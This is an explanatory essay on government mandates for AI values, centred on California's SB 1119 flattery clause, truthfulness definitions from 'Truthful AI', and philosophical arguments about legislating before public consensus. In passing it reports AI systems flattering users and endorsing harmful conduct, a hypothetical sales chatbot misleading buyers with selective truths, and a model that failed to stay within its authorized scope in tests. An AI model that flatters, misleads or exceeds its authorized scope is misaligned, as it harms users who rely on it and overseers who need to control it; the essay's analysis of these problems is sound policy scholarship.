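# Legislating AI values and honesty standards before the public agrees on them

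## What it means to put an AI value into law

A value mandate is a binding government rule on what an artificial intelligence (AI) system must aim at, say or refuse to say. Most AI regulation instead governs who may use a system, for what purpose and with whose data. China requires AI services to uphold socialist values, American federal agencies have adopted rules on truthful and politically neutral AI, and some American states now regulate how chatbots talk to children. Lawmakers and officials have often written such rules while people still disagree about what "neutral", "honest" or "flattering" should mean for a machine. Scholars, companies and civil-liberties groups also disagree about whether governments should have waited.

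California's Senate Bill 1119, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 10, 2026, is a small and fairly clear example. Lawmakers named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026). The law covers companion chatbots, which are conversational AI systems that can sustain a human-like relationship across many interactions. The National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* lists customer-service and video-game bots among the exemptions. General-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini can still qualify, as legislative staff noted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119* (2026), an analysis of an earlier draft.

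From July 1, 2027, any operator that lets minors use such a chatbot must take "reasonable measures" to stop it from doing fourteen listed things. Most are obvious dangers, such as encouraging self-harm or simulating romantic interest in a child. The thirteenth is "using excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context", according to the enacted text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

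The act does not define "excessive", although the June draft did. That draft treated a reply as sycophantic if it validated what the user wanted mainly in order to keep the user engaged, and as excessively sycophantic if it was likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or choice. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection traced that wording to California's existing privacy law, which uses it for manipulative interface design. Legislators dropped both definitions before the final vote. Suppose a chatbot tells a fourteen-year-old that her first short story is wonderful. Under the June wording, a prosecutor would have had to consider the purpose of the praise and its likely effect on her judgment. The question under the enacted wording is whether the praise fits the occasion, and two good English teachers might disagree about that.

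The operator's own staff first decide which measures count as reasonable. Independent auditors come next, starting by 2029, though operators with less than $500 million in yearly revenue are exempt until 2032. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and a child who suffers actual harm can sue. Judges would then settle the meaning case by case, since the act doesn't assign any agency to write a definition. FIRE, an American free-speech group, has objected to this vagueness, asking what counts as excessive praise and arguing that it will push developers to suppress lawful speech.

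### How a model acquires its values

For a regulator, a model's "values" are stable tendencies in its outputs, such as a tendency to flatter. These tendencies build up in roughly four places, without anyone entering them as a list. Knowing those places helps show what a flattery rule would act on.

Most of a model's training consists of predicting text. The network receives a sequence of tokens (pieces of words) and predicts the next one, and the training program adjusts the network's connections to reduce the error. Over trillions of words, the network picks up facts and grammar, along with the prejudices and mistakes of the people who wrote the text. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves, often by having people rate its answers and training it toward the ones they rated well. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection traced sycophancy to this stage, where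 a model tuned to seem helpful tends to drift toward agreeing with the user. The developer or operator then places standing instructions, called the system prompt, ahead of every conversation. Finally, a filter may check each output and block it before the user sees it.

A statute can change a model's behavior only by giving the people who train and deploy it a reason to make different choices, and some of those choices reduce flattery better than others. A filter that reads one message at a time will catch an obscenity but will struggle to catch praise that is excessive only in light of the last forty messages. An instruction in the system prompt is easy to add, but the model may not follow it reliably. Changing the ratings used in training addresses flattery nearer its source. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general took this approach when they wrote to the major developers and asked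 them, among other things, to train their human raters on sycophancy. Adam's Law leaves the choice of method to the operator.

Developers also have a commercial incentive not to reduce flattery. The committee's staff cited an experiment by Stanford computer scientists in which AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behavior 49% more often than human answers did. Users trusted the agreeable systems more and wanted to keep using them. If that result holds in ordinary use, a developer that cuts flattery loses engagement, which is one reason to doubt that the market will fix the problem on its own.

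FIRE lists nearly the same points of control (training data, fine-tuning, system prompts and filters) and argues that each is an expressive choice by the developer, which the First Amendment protects. Someone could therefore challenge a value mandate at any of these points on free-speech grounds.

### Accuracy, truthfulness, honesty, neutrality and alignment

Public debate tends to treat these words as near-synonyms. They come apart as soon as somebody has to enforce one of them. The clearest treatment is by Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, who gave three definitions, each holding for every statement S:

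- A system is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- It is honest if, whenever it states S, it believes S.
- It is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

"Believes" here means only that the system internally represents S as true, and Evans and colleagues left open how to establish that. Under these definitions, a system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, but honesty alone does not guarantee that what the system says is true.

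Their example of a common error shows why. When users asked early language models what happens if you break a mirror, the models sometimes answered that it brings seven years of bad luck, because much human writing repeats this superstition. If a model has absorbed the superstition so thoroughly that it represents the claim as true, its answer is honest but untruthful. Its accuracy, meaning how often its statements match the facts, may still be excellent, since this is one error among thousands of correct answers. It also remains ideologically neutral, because the superstition doesn't favor any political or moral camp. If the model instead represents the superstition as false but repeats it to please a user who plainly enjoys folklore, it is dishonest and sycophantic as well as untruthful, even though it gives the same answer word for word.

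Alignment is another distinct property. Evans and colleagues described it as the attempt to build systems motivated to help a human principal (the person or firm the system works for) achieve their goals. A sales assistant that misleads customers because the shop wants it to is aligned with the shop but dishonest to customers. A law that required "aligned" AI without naming the principal would not resolve this conflict.

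A regulator who can't inspect an AI system's beliefs has reason to require truthfulness rather than honesty, because checking whether a statement is true doesn't require a theory of what the system represents internally. Truthfulness alone is too strict a standard, though, because nobody avoids all error. As a compromise, *Truthful AI* proposes penalizing negligent falsehoods, which are false statements that a system should have been able to recognize as unacceptably likely to be false. The mirror answer clearly fails that test, whether or not the system believes it. However, a system that says nothing counts as perfectly truthful and perfectly honest, so a rule that only punishes falsehoods also rewards silence.

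The everyday word "honesty" covers more than the formal definition, since most people would also call it dishonest to create a false impression with true statements. Flattery fits the formal definition even less. "What a great question" is neither true nor false, so no truthfulness rule can cover it, yet frequent flattery may serve a child badly. California's clause is a rule against sycophancy and only partly a rule about honesty. Another item in the same list bars a chatbot from claiming to be "sentient, conscious, capable of emotion, or human". That item covers both the plainly false claim that a chatbot is human and the claim that it is conscious, even though philosophers and scientists still dispute whether a machine could be.

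### Kinds of mandate

Mandates differ in what they require of a developer. An outcome rule requires a result, such as truthful or neutral answers, but leaves the method open. A conduct ban prohibits particular behavior, as the flattery clause does. A disclosure rule requires the developer to give someone information. A procedural step requires the developer to carry out a process, such as a test, an audit or a consultation, whatever the findings. The term "procedural mandate" usefully covers the last two, as long as the rule doesn't prescribe the value the developer must reach.

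Adam's Law uses nearly all of these at once. Besides the fourteen conduct clauses, the text on GovBuddy requires operators to remind children periodically that they are talking to an AI system, publish a child safety policy, document a risk assessment before releasing a new chatbot, and submit to an audit every two years. Operators must also "reasonably mitigate" any child-safety risk that the assessment finds, which comes close to an outcome rule. The auditors have to report on the operator's controls for complying with the conduct clauses, which cover flattery among other things, so even a procedure that sounds neutral about values is partly a way of enforcing a value the legislature had already picked.

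Rules also differ in the instrument that carries them, and here the question of democratic backing becomes concrete.

| Instrument | Who adopts it | Whom it reaches | Did a legislature vote on the AI value? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A legislature, usually with an executive's signature | Everyone within its terms | Yes |
| Executive order | A president or governor | Government agencies directly, companies indirectly | No |
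| Agency policy statement | The heads of an agency | Companies under the agency's authority, through the prospect of enforcement under an older law | No |
| Purchasing condition | Officials who buy AI for the government | Companies that want to sell to it | Usually not |
| Technical standard | A standards committee | Whoever a law, regulator or contract ties to it | Usually not |

Elected representatives voted on the value itself only for the measures in the first row, which include the flattery clause. The American federal rules on neutrality came through an executive order and purchasing conditions, and China sets out the details of its ideological requirement in a technical standard. Officials can often cite a statute as authority for these instruments. For instance, a policy statement on deceptive AI rests on consumer-protection law that Congress passed decades before chatbots existed.

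In *Recentering Public Values in AI Governance* (2025), Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger, two Berkeley scholars of technology regulation, use the name "governance-by-design" for deliberate efforts to embed values or policies in technology. They worry about all such efforts because officials and firms can use them to hide their aims, and because the public can no longer see a choice between values once it is built into the technical details.

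### Four meanings of consensus

Critics who object that a value mandate arrived before consensus may mean any of four things by "consensus." The first two are a majority in polls and a majority of legislators. The third, overlapping consensus, is more demanding. The political philosopher John Rawls developed this idea, in which people with different moral outlooks all accept a rule, each for their own reasons. Unlike parties to a mere truce, they think the rule is right and would keep to it even if they gained the power to change it. The fourth is near-unanimity, which means that almost everyone endorses something, whatever their reasons.

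Broad principles can win near-unanimous support. In *What Do We Want From AI?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, John P. Nelson reports a survey of more than 2,000 Americans by the policy scholar Barry Bozeman, in which over 90% supported principles including freedom of speech and gender equality. But Nelson adds that everybody favors fairness in the abstract, and people then fight bitterly over affirmative action. Agreement seems to shrink as a principle becomes specific enough to enforce, as a legal mandate must be.

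Adam's Law passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to *A Victory for Children*, a press release from Senator Steve Padilla's office. It is much less clear what those legislators thought about flattery. The flattery clause takes up a single line in a text of some 5,900 words, and a member who cared only about suicide prevention had good reason to vote yes. CalMatters' *SB 1119* (2026) lists six minutes of debate on the Senate floor and seven in the Assembly on the last day. The text also doesn't define flattery, so two members could have supported the same words while imagining quite different chatbots.

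Most Californians may well like the clause, but a statute can win nearly every legislator's vote without majority public support for any particular reading of its words, so the vote count can't show whether that support exists. Californians might have had a more direct say through a ballot measure on chatbots and children, which OpenAI and the advocacy group Common Sense Media proposed earlier in 2026. The two organizations halted it after child-safety and civil-society groups attacked both its content and how it had come about. According to committee staff, both supporters and opponents of the bill preferred the ordinary legislative process.

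The bill's backers included the California Catholic Conference, the Los Angeles school district and Common Sense Media. Their support looks something like what Rawls called an overlapping consensus. OpenAI's support is harder to classify, since a company may back a rule because it thinks the rule is right or to avoid a worse one. Rawls would count only the first kind of support toward such a consensus.

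### Three positions and what divides them

Some people argue that governments should set standards for AI systems now and let public agreement follow, because early habits will be hard to undo. Others think the state should impose a value only after the public broadly accepts it, because a rule people don't agree with encourages evasion and gives power to whoever interprets it. A third group wants the law to require disclosure, testing and consultation, but leave the choice of values open.

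Few writers fit one camp. Nelson, in Issues in Science and Technology, wants governments to act before severe harms appear, which favors early legislation, but also wants far more public deliberation about what the rules should protect. Mulligan and Bamberger advise designs that preserve "flexibility rather than fixing values" wherever possible, which suits the procedural camp, but they also care about the outcome and would put human rights first. Evans and colleagues thought early truthfulness standards might last for decades, like constitutions. That led them to argue for starting work soon and to warn that political interests could capture the bodies that judge what is true.

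Much of the disagreement is about facts. One is how much people already agree on what AI should value once the wording is specific. If they agree a great deal, waiting does little harm and legislating early carries little risk. People also disagree about whether passing a law wins the public over or hardens resistance, and whether anyone can test a system for honesty or neutrality well enough to penalize a failure. Without a usable test, whoever judges compliance decides what the mandate means, so it matters who ends up controlling the standard and whether a later government could bend it. In the United States, there is also the question of how much of this the First Amendment permits. A rule written early will contain mistakes, so its defenders need to explain how officials would enforce it and then revise it. Adam's Law schedules new audits every two years but sets no date for revisiting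 the word "excessive".

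## The case for legislating before the public agrees

Most people who want early legislation see some value in public agreement, but they argue that a legislature may act before it arrives. They give five reasons: companies already choose the values, companies can drop the standards they set for themselves, delay makes standards more expensive, harm continues in the meantime, and legislatures exist to settle matters on which people disagree. Someone could accept some of these reasons and reject others.

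### Developers already choose

During post-training, someone decides what counts as a good answer when a user asks a chatbot about abortion. Without a law, a company makes that decision, and it keeps doing so while the government waits for the public to agree. Voters did not choose the company's managers, and its revenue may depend on keeping users in conversation. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor who studies technology regulation, said in the University of Oxford's *Large language models pose risk to society and need tighter regulation* (2024) that current incentives favor limiting developers' liability and maximizing profit over making the technology more truthful.

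In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its flagship model, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI ran the tests, judged the results and decided whether to release the model, which supports the claim that companies make consequential choices about how AI behaves. The decision gives no reason to think OpenAI chose badly, since the company put caution ahead of a release. It also concerned control of the model, which people probably dispute much less than neutrality or flattery.

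The best reply is that a law would give the choice to officials, who have their own interests. An incumbent government would like chatbots to speak well of it. Companies at least compete, so a user who dislikes one chatbot's politics can try another, whereas a law would impose one choice on everybody. This reply is stronger for political slant than for flattery. Users can notice a slant and leave, but they are less likely to leave a chatbot that flatters them, given the Stanford finding that people trusted the agreeable systems more. Competition may therefore keep chatbots politically varied while making flattery worse.

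### Companies can drop voluntary standards

Some developers have written demanding standards without a law requiring them, but a developer can withdraw a voluntary standard that others rely on. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but a rewritten policy that took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Under the new policy, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

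A company that pledges to stop will lose ground if its rivals continue, so its pledge is weakest when keeping it would put the company at a disadvantage. A law that binds all the rivals removes that reason to break the pledge, at least within one country.

Anthropic's reversal shows that a company can drop a prominent safety promise without anyone else's consent. But this was one company's promise about severe risks, and a developer that abandoned an honesty standard might lose customers, which Anthropic did not have to fear. Seven months later, OpenAI delayed GPT-6.1 Astra despite the same competitive pressure, which is some evidence on the other side. Governments can also reverse their commitments, since a legislature can repeal a statute and a new president can revoke an executive order in a day.

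A less intrusive remedy is to let companies write their own standards and punish them for breaking their word. Consumer-protection law already treats some broken public promises as deception. But that would not have applied to Anthropic, which changed its policy openly before acting on it. Keeping a standard in place after a company changes its mind requires a rule the company can't rewrite.

### Delay makes standards more expensive

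David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, a government can easily change how it develops but doesn't know what harm the technology will do. By the time the harm is obvious, firms have built on the technology and people depend on it, so changing it is slow and expensive. Philosophers of technology call this the dilemma of control, or the Collingridge dilemma.

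People who favor early law worry more about the second half of the dilemma, that a technology becomes harder to regulate once it is widely used. A ban on flattery takes little from a company that has never sold a flattering companion chatbot, but a company with millions of attached users loses revenue, and those users may complain on its behalf. Evans and colleagues added that the amount of AI speech might grow dramatically over the coming decades, which would make early precedents unusually important. In 2021 they could still describe AI-written text as relatively rare. It no longer is, so part of the period when legislating is easiest has already passed.

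They also thought some law would probably come even if legislators waited. In *AMA on Truthful AI*, an online question-and-answer session held in October 2021 just after the paper appeared, one of the paper's writers predicted that repeated and novel AI deception would lead governments or companies to regulate it in some way. Existing law on human deception might be hard to apply to AI, which would add to the pressure. If that is right, a standard that isn't prepared early will probably be written in a hurry after a scandal. Adam's Law partly fits this pattern, since it followed a teenager's death and reached its final vote without a definition of sycophancy.

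Collingridge himself concluded that, because governments can rarely foresee a technology's effects, they should prefer decisions they can correct quickly and cheaply once they learn more. A law mandating AI values can become as hard to correct as a technology. Once developers have built compliance teams around a definition of truth or flattery, and auditors earn their living from it, many people have a stake in keeping it. Legislators also struggle to foresee which problems will matter. If they had written a truthfulness rule in 2021 around GPT-3's tendency to repeat superstitions, they would have missed the flattery that worried California five years later. The argument from timing supports early laws that are easy to amend, but gives much weaker support to early laws in general.

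### Harm continues while people disagree

Governments don't usually wait for consensus before stopping one party from hurting another. If a chatbot encourages a child to harm herself, it would be odd to ask whether the public agrees on a theory of machine values. This is the easiest of the five arguments to accept, but it applies to the fewest cases. The less obvious the harm, the more the public's disagreement about values becomes a disagreement about what counts as harm. For example, a legislator who bans "excessive" praise has to decide that the praise does damage.

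False AI statements can damage shared knowledge. If people can't tell them from true ones, they will protect themselves by rejecting both, as Evans and colleagues pointed out. This also harms people who never use a chatbot, since they rely on doctors, teachers and journalists who do. As with pollution, a customer choosing between chatbots has little reason to consider the harm to others.

### *Truthful AI* and a higher standard for machines

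Most later proposals for an AI duty of honesty draw on or overlap with *Truthful AI*, a paper by researchers at OpenAI and at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Global Priorities Institute. The paper is less concerned with random mistakes than with selection. A system trained to sell will choose the statements most likely to lead to a sale. If truth isn't one of the criteria, the system will end up telling some falsehoods because they sell, and it can fit a different one to each of a million customers. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the developer may not know.

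Evans and colleagues gave two reasons for holding machines to a higher standard than people, both based on how poorly the usual ways of punishing lies fit machines. First, courts often look for an intention to deceive, which is hard to establish for a chatbot. Second, firms stay honest partly because an employee who lies may be personally liable. A chatbot can't be held liable in that way, so responsibility has to fall on somebody behind it.

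The other reason is that strict honesty rules do less harm when they apply to AI than when they apply to people. A law punishing every careless falsehood people utter would require intolerable surveillance and frighten them out of ordinary conversation. Developers can record what a chatbot outputs and automate much of the checking. AI systems may also be able to meet a standard that few people could, and most of us care less about a machine's freedom to lie than about a person's. That last point is the most open to challenge, and FIRE's free-speech objection starts there, because a limit on a chatbot's output also limits the developer who built it and the user who wants to read it.

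A law on AI honesty has to specify what it forbids. If it banned damaging falsehoods, a regulator would have to trace the consequences of each statement and would miss harm that victims never discovered. A ban on dishonest statements would require inspecting a system's beliefs, which is difficult. A developer who profits from a false claim could also evade this ban by training a system to represent the claim as true, so that the system would pass as honest.

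A standard of negligent falsehood avoids both problems, but it requires someone to decide what a system should have recognized as false. Evans and colleagues tied this to what AI systems of the day could recognize, so the standard gets stricter as the technology improves. An excusable error in 2021 might count as negligent in 2026 without any change to the rule, much as a doctor's duty of care changes with medical knowledge.

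They suggested penalizing overconfidence on questions that evaluators can't settle. A flat statement that a high minimum wage doesn't reduce employment might be negligent, while one that reported the balance of evidence and the disagreement about it would pass. A reader in the online discussion of the paper objected that people also fight over which questions are controversial. Partisans who consider a question settled may find the cautious version insulting.

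Before a system's release, a certification body would assess whether it was robustly truthful, and an adjudication body would later rule on individual statements that somebody had challenged. If a chatbot told a tenant the wrong notice period and the tenant complained, the adjudicator would look up the correct period and then consider whether a system of that generation should have got it right. The chatbot's answer would probably be negligent if the period had been in a public statute for ten years, but probably not if a court had changed it that morning. Developers would need both stages, because no test before release covers everything that users later ask.

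The discussion also shows how much judgment such a body would exercise. One reader complained that PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organization, had taken a Donald Trump claim about guns literally and a Joe Biden claim about spreading the coronavirus loosely. A defender of the paper answered that Trump deserved a somewhat larger penalty because he had said "whatsoever", which stresses the literal meaning. The critic thought Biden's "cannot" was stronger, because "I will not go to Liverpool this year" may well be true, but "I cannot" is false. Both argued in good faith over a couple of sentences and still didn't agree on which was worse.

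Evans and colleagues hoped that more precise procedures would narrow this discretion. A draft scoring method, which they left out of the final paper, rated each statement's falsehood from 0 to 1 and raised it to the fourth power, an exponent that was a best guess. This made one definitely false statement count for far more than four statements that are each only 75% true. The definite falsehood scores 1, while the other four together score 4 × 0.25⁴, or about 0.016. A formula like this makes the penalties consistent, but someone still has to supply the probabilities.

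### Who judges the truth, and whether the law must

"Truthful AI", by Evans and colleagues, warns that political interests could capture the bodies that judge truth and use them for propaganda or censorship. Even without deliberate capture, an official mechanism might entrench one view of the truth and discourage people from correcting it. Evans and colleagues therefore wanted rules that require systems to avoid egregious untruths without forcing them to conform. They considered having several evaluation bodies, so that no single one decided what was true, but noted that this makes it more likely that at least one will be captured. Decentralized systems such as Wikipedia or prediction markets might be harder to capture because their many contributors are scattered and hard to identify.

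Readers found this too hopeful. One pointed out that prediction markets and open-source software work where errors show up quickly, as when a program crashes. There is no such quick test for explanations of why two social groups have different incomes. Another observed that a sixteenth-century society using the same methods would have certified an AI that recommended leeches for fever. An evaluator who can't check a claim against the world will tend to check it against what respectable people believe, so a truthfulness mandate passed before the public agrees might enforce the consensus of experts or officials.

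The defenders replied that capture is a matter of degree. Most questions people ask AI systems, such as those about chemistry or whether a doctor has the right specialty, have little to do with politics, and AI systems still got many of them wrong. The defenders argued that critics should compare an evaluator's whole record with the available alternatives rather than rest their case on a famous mistake. This seems right for chemistry but is less reassuring for the small share of questions that decide elections, which a government would most want to influence. One critic also worried that even a mildly biased evaluator could teach a system to serve the bias, even in answers that looked unpolitical.

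In the same discussion, a reply from the paper's side suggested that standards could be "opt-in". People would choose whether their AI system followed a truthfulness standard and which of several competing evaluators to trust, and governments would not need to impose anything on all systems. *Truthful AI* treats industry-led certification and central legislation as alternatives that could each raise average truthfulness. In *AMA on Truthful AI*, the paper's writers named no regulation they were yet ready to push for and wanted more groundwork first on building and recognizing truthful systems. One of them, though, would have been surprised if the right answer were to oppose all regulation. The paper therefore strongly supports developing standards early, but its support for enacting them early is fairly weak.

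### Whether truthfulness standards would do net harm

Critics of the proposal have gone further and argued that a truthfulness standard adopted soon would leave users worse off. Their main point is that people can mislead without saying anything false. Suppose a used-car chatbot earns its owner money by selling a car with a failing gearbox. A truthfulness rule stops it from calling the gearbox sound, but it can still praise the seats, mention how many families love the model, and change the subject. If the owner still profits when customers are misled, training will push the system toward whatever methods the rule allows.

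The certificate may then make things worse, because customers who know a chatbot has passed a truthfulness test will be less careful. Without the test, they might have caught a few crude lies and learned to be suspicious. One reader of *Truthful AI* feared prestigious "Ministries of Truth" whose approval would lend credibility to a party line, and thought people were safer when AI systems talked obvious nonsense. *AMA on Truthful AI* gives a decent answer to this version of the worry. Systems that constantly produce wild falsehoods aren't useful, so developers will make them fairly accurate on uncontroversial topics anyway. Human charlatans also keep devoted followers despite saying dubious things, so people may never become suspicious even without a certificate.

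Another objection concerns penalties. Evans and colleagues wanted to judge a system's statements rather than trace their effects, so the penalty would depend on how false a statement was. But a glaring error often does less harm than a subtle one, because readers notice it. Suppose the two cause the same expected harm when they occur, but the glaring one carries four times the penalty. Suppose also that a developer can make one rarer only by making the other more common, so that halving the chance p of a glaring error doubles the chance q of a subtle one. The product pq then stays fixed, say at k².

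- To minimize harm, the developer should minimize p + q, which gives p = q = k and a total of 2k.
- To minimize penalties, the developer minimizes 4p + q, which gives p = k/2 and q = 2k, a total of 2.5k.

The penalty has produced 25% more harm than necessary. The numbers are invented, and real developers can often reduce both errors at once, but a real penalty could plausibly distort behavior in the same direction. A regulator could reduce this distortion by weighing harm as well, but would then have to trace consequences, a difficult task that the standard was meant to avoid.

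Evans and colleagues proposed a partial remedy for misleading truths, called truthfulness amplification. The user, or an evaluator, asks the system follow-up questions, such as whether a trusted third party would judge its last answer misleading. If the chatbot must answer truthfully, the car buyer's follow-up question exposes the evasion about the gearbox. Most buyers won't think to ask, and a system with a lot of data about its users might predict which ones will. The technique therefore seems more useful to certifiers than to customers, because a certifier can ask thousands of such questions before release.

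The case for net harm depends on systems shifting to subtler methods while users trust them more. That is most likely where a developer gains by misleading people, as in sales or political persuasion. It is much less likely for ordinary mistakes, like giving a tenant the wrong notice period, where nothing in the system's training rewards misleading the user. A standard could help with such mistakes even if it did nothing about manipulation, as long as the certificate made its limits clear. A separate question is how well anyone can measure truthfulness or honesty in practice, and a penalty would be hard to defend without a workable test.

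### A legal duty to tell the truth

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) focus mainly on ordinary mistakes in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* They introduced the term "careless speech" for answers that are plausible, helpful and confident but contain factual errors, misleading references or biased information. One such answer may do little damage, but they worry that millions of them will gradually degrade knowledge and make it more uniform, affecting science, education and democratic debate. Fraud and defamation cases usually need an identifiable deception or victim, so those laws might not cover such gradual harm.

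Wachter and colleagues looked for an existing truth duty in European human rights law, the Artificial Intelligence Act, the Digital Services Act and product liability rules, and found only limited duties that apply to particular sectors. The Royal Society's news release, carried by Scimex as *Transparency needed to tackle lying AI*, describes their remedy as a route to a legal truth duty for providers of both narrow and general-purpose language models. A legal duty would also cover careless providers, who could stay outside the opt-in scheme that defenders of *Truthful AI* suggested.

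Their proposal also answers part of the complaint that the public hasn't yet agreed. Providers would have to align their models with truth through "open, democratic processes", so the legislature would impose the duty first and the public would help work out what it requires. Much of the disagreement would then be about how to design those processes, including who takes part and what happens when a majority is mistaken. A vote can legitimately decide how cautious a medical chatbot should be, but not whether a drug works. The predicted harm is also a weaker ground for urgency than an injury to a particular child, because it depends on a forecast of the combined effect of many small errors.

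### Legislating is a way of disagreeing

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron, in *Law and Disagreement* (1999), treats disagreement as the normal condition in which people need law. People see a need to act together but disagree about what to do, a situation he calls the circumstances of politics. If they had to agree first, they would rarely act on anything important. Majority voting lets them settle on one course while giving each person's view equal weight, and the losers can respect the result as fair even though they think it wrong. On this account, voting on AI flattery while citizens still argue about it is an ordinary part of a legislature's work.

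Waldron's theory also addresses the problem that supporters of Adam's Law may have had quite different chatbots in mind. He argued that members of a large and diverse assembly often share nothing except the text they voted on, so authority lies in the text rather than in their private intentions. The flattery clause can therefore be legitimate law without any common understanding of "excessive", although this doesn't help a developer decide what to build.

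The argument is weakest in its premise that people need to act together. A country doesn't obviously need one rule on how a chatbot should discuss abortion, the way it needs one on which side of the road to drive. Waldron's circumstances may not arise when users can choose among systems without hurting anyone else. They arise more clearly when a choice affects children or damages knowledge that everybody relies on. The argument also covers only what a legislature votes on, so it lends little support to an executive order or a purchasing condition that fixes the meaning of neutrality without such a vote.

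Edmund Burke's view of a legislator's duty offers a further defense. In 1774 he told the voters of Bristol, who had just elected him to Parliament, that a representative owes them "not his industry only, but his judgment". He accepted that their opinions deserved great weight but refused to treat their instructions as binding, because members of Parliament had to hear the arguments and decide for the whole nation. Most people have never had reason to think about how post-training produces sycophancy. On Burke's view, a legislator who has studied it may act on what she has learned, and would fail her constituents if she waited for them to agree.

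Burke's defense depends on legislators deliberating. California's committee staff did careful work on Adam's Law, but members debated it only briefly on the floor on its last day. The defense also depends on voters being able to judge the result afterwards. Burke's own constituents did judge him. He had taken unpopular positions on Irish trade and Catholic relief, and in 1780 he withdrew from the contest at Bristol because he expected to lose. A mandate on what AI systems say about politics could weaken that check, because voters would increasingly learn about their representatives from systems whose standards those representatives had set. This concern hardly applies to a rule against encouraging self-harm. Burke's argument is therefore strongest for mandates far from politics and weakest for official definitions of truth or neutrality.

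## The case for persuading the public first

People who want the public persuaded before the state mandates a value can still support many laws. They generally accept that the state should punish companies for defrauding customers, and most would stop a chatbot from encouraging a child to harm herself. They object when the state picks a value on which citizens still disagree, such as what counts as a neutral answer about abortion, and requires every system to adopt it. They think such a rule has weak authority over people who reject it and may be mistaken. The rule may also produce the public agreement it lacked at the start, and a later government will inherit the power to interpret it.

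Much of the current argument comes from responses to a proposal by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency. In July 2026 the FTC said that steering a model away from a correct answer without telling users can amount to deception, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026). Critics of the proposal included the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, and the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which applies economics to legal policy.

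### Reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls observed that free people don't converge on one religion or moral philosophy. They weigh evidence differently and have lived different lives, so they would disagree even if they all reasoned well. Yet the state enforces its laws against all of them. Rawls concluded that a government uses its power legitimately only under a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse. Citizens therefore owe one another what he called a duty of civility. As *Artificial Persons* (2026) explains, they must justify their political positions by a shared conception of justice rather than by their own religion or philosophy. "Reasonable" excludes people who refuse fair terms of cooperation, so their objections alone don't make a constitution illegitimate.

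Laws against fraud and physical injury pass this test easily. If a used-car chatbot calls a failing gearbox sound, a Catholic, a utilitarian and a libertarian will all condemn it, and the state can punish the seller without taking sides among them. A law requiring neutrality on abortion is much harder to justify, because an official has to decide whether a system may call a fetus a child and whether refusing to answer favors one side. Reasonable citizens don't share the beliefs that would settle those points. Rawls himself ran into trouble when he wrote in a footnote that any reasonable balance of the relevant political values would give women a right to abortion in the first trimester. After critics objected, he explained that he had meant this as an opinion, not an argument. An agency writing a neutrality standard would probably have at least as much trouble.

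The same rule can also pass or fail depending on the reason a legislator gives for it. Adam's Law, for instance, bars a chatbot from claiming to be conscious. A legislator who votes for it out of a belief that only God can create a mind relies on a doctrine that many citizens reject. Another might say that nobody knows whether a machine could be conscious, and that a child shouldn't become attached to a chatbot because of an unsupported claim. Almost anyone can weigh that reason, whatever their religious beliefs.

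Rawls's argument supports delay less than it first appears to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Limits of Law*, his followers apply the constraint to constitutional essentials and matters of basic justice, and an ordinary consumer statute may be neither. The constraint might extend to rules on how chatbots discuss elections, since citizens govern themselves partly through what they learn from those discussions, but extending it to rules on flattery looks strained. Rawls also asked whether citizens could reasonably accept a justification, not whether they already had, so a legislature could meet his standard before persuading the public. Years of public argument would still be useful as evidence, because a reason that survives them is more likely to be one that people of different outlooks can share.

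Another reply comes from legal theory. Caputo (2024), in *Rules, Cases, and Reasoning*, argues that a democratic authority can issue a general rule and let its application to particular cases establish what it means. People then come to agree on what the rule requires in practice while still disagreeing about values. Judges may define California's term "excessive" this way. But a developer has to train a model for millions of users before the first case reaches a court. Caputo suggests using AI to create cases that give rules their meaning, which might provide guidance sooner.

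### Why agreement may not be enough

If persuasion leads nine in ten citizens to support a particular value for AI, there is still the old question of whether the law may enforce it. In 1957 the British government's Wolfenden Committee recommended that homosexual acts between consenting adults in private should no longer be a crime, because it held that some private morality is "not the law's business".

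Two years later, the English judge Patrick Devlin rejected that reasoning in a lecture, *The Enforcement of Morals* (1959). He argued that shared moral ideas hold a society together, so a society may use law to protect them just as it protects its government. He saw no theoretical limit to this power, but he denied that a majority's disapproval is enough to justify using it. He pointed out that nine men in ten may dislike what the tenth is doing and still think it none of their business.

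Devlin's own test was demanding. It asked whether any twelve people drawn at random could be expected to agree unanimously after discussion. If 90% of the public holds a view, the chance that twelve random people all hold it before discussion is only about 28% (0.9¹²). At 99% support, the chance is about 89%. Discussion could raise or lower these odds. Devlin also required a deliberate judgment that the practice injures society, and he wanted the law to tolerate as much individual freedom as society could safely allow. He eventually supported decriminalizing private homosexual acts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

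He added that "in any new matter of morals the law should be slow to act". Indignation may fade within a generation, but the statute remains, and repealing it then looks like approval of the conduct. The advice fits AI well because public feeling about flattering chatbots is only a few years old. A legislator who proposed deleting California's flattery clause in 2040 would have to answer the charge that she was letting companies manipulate children.

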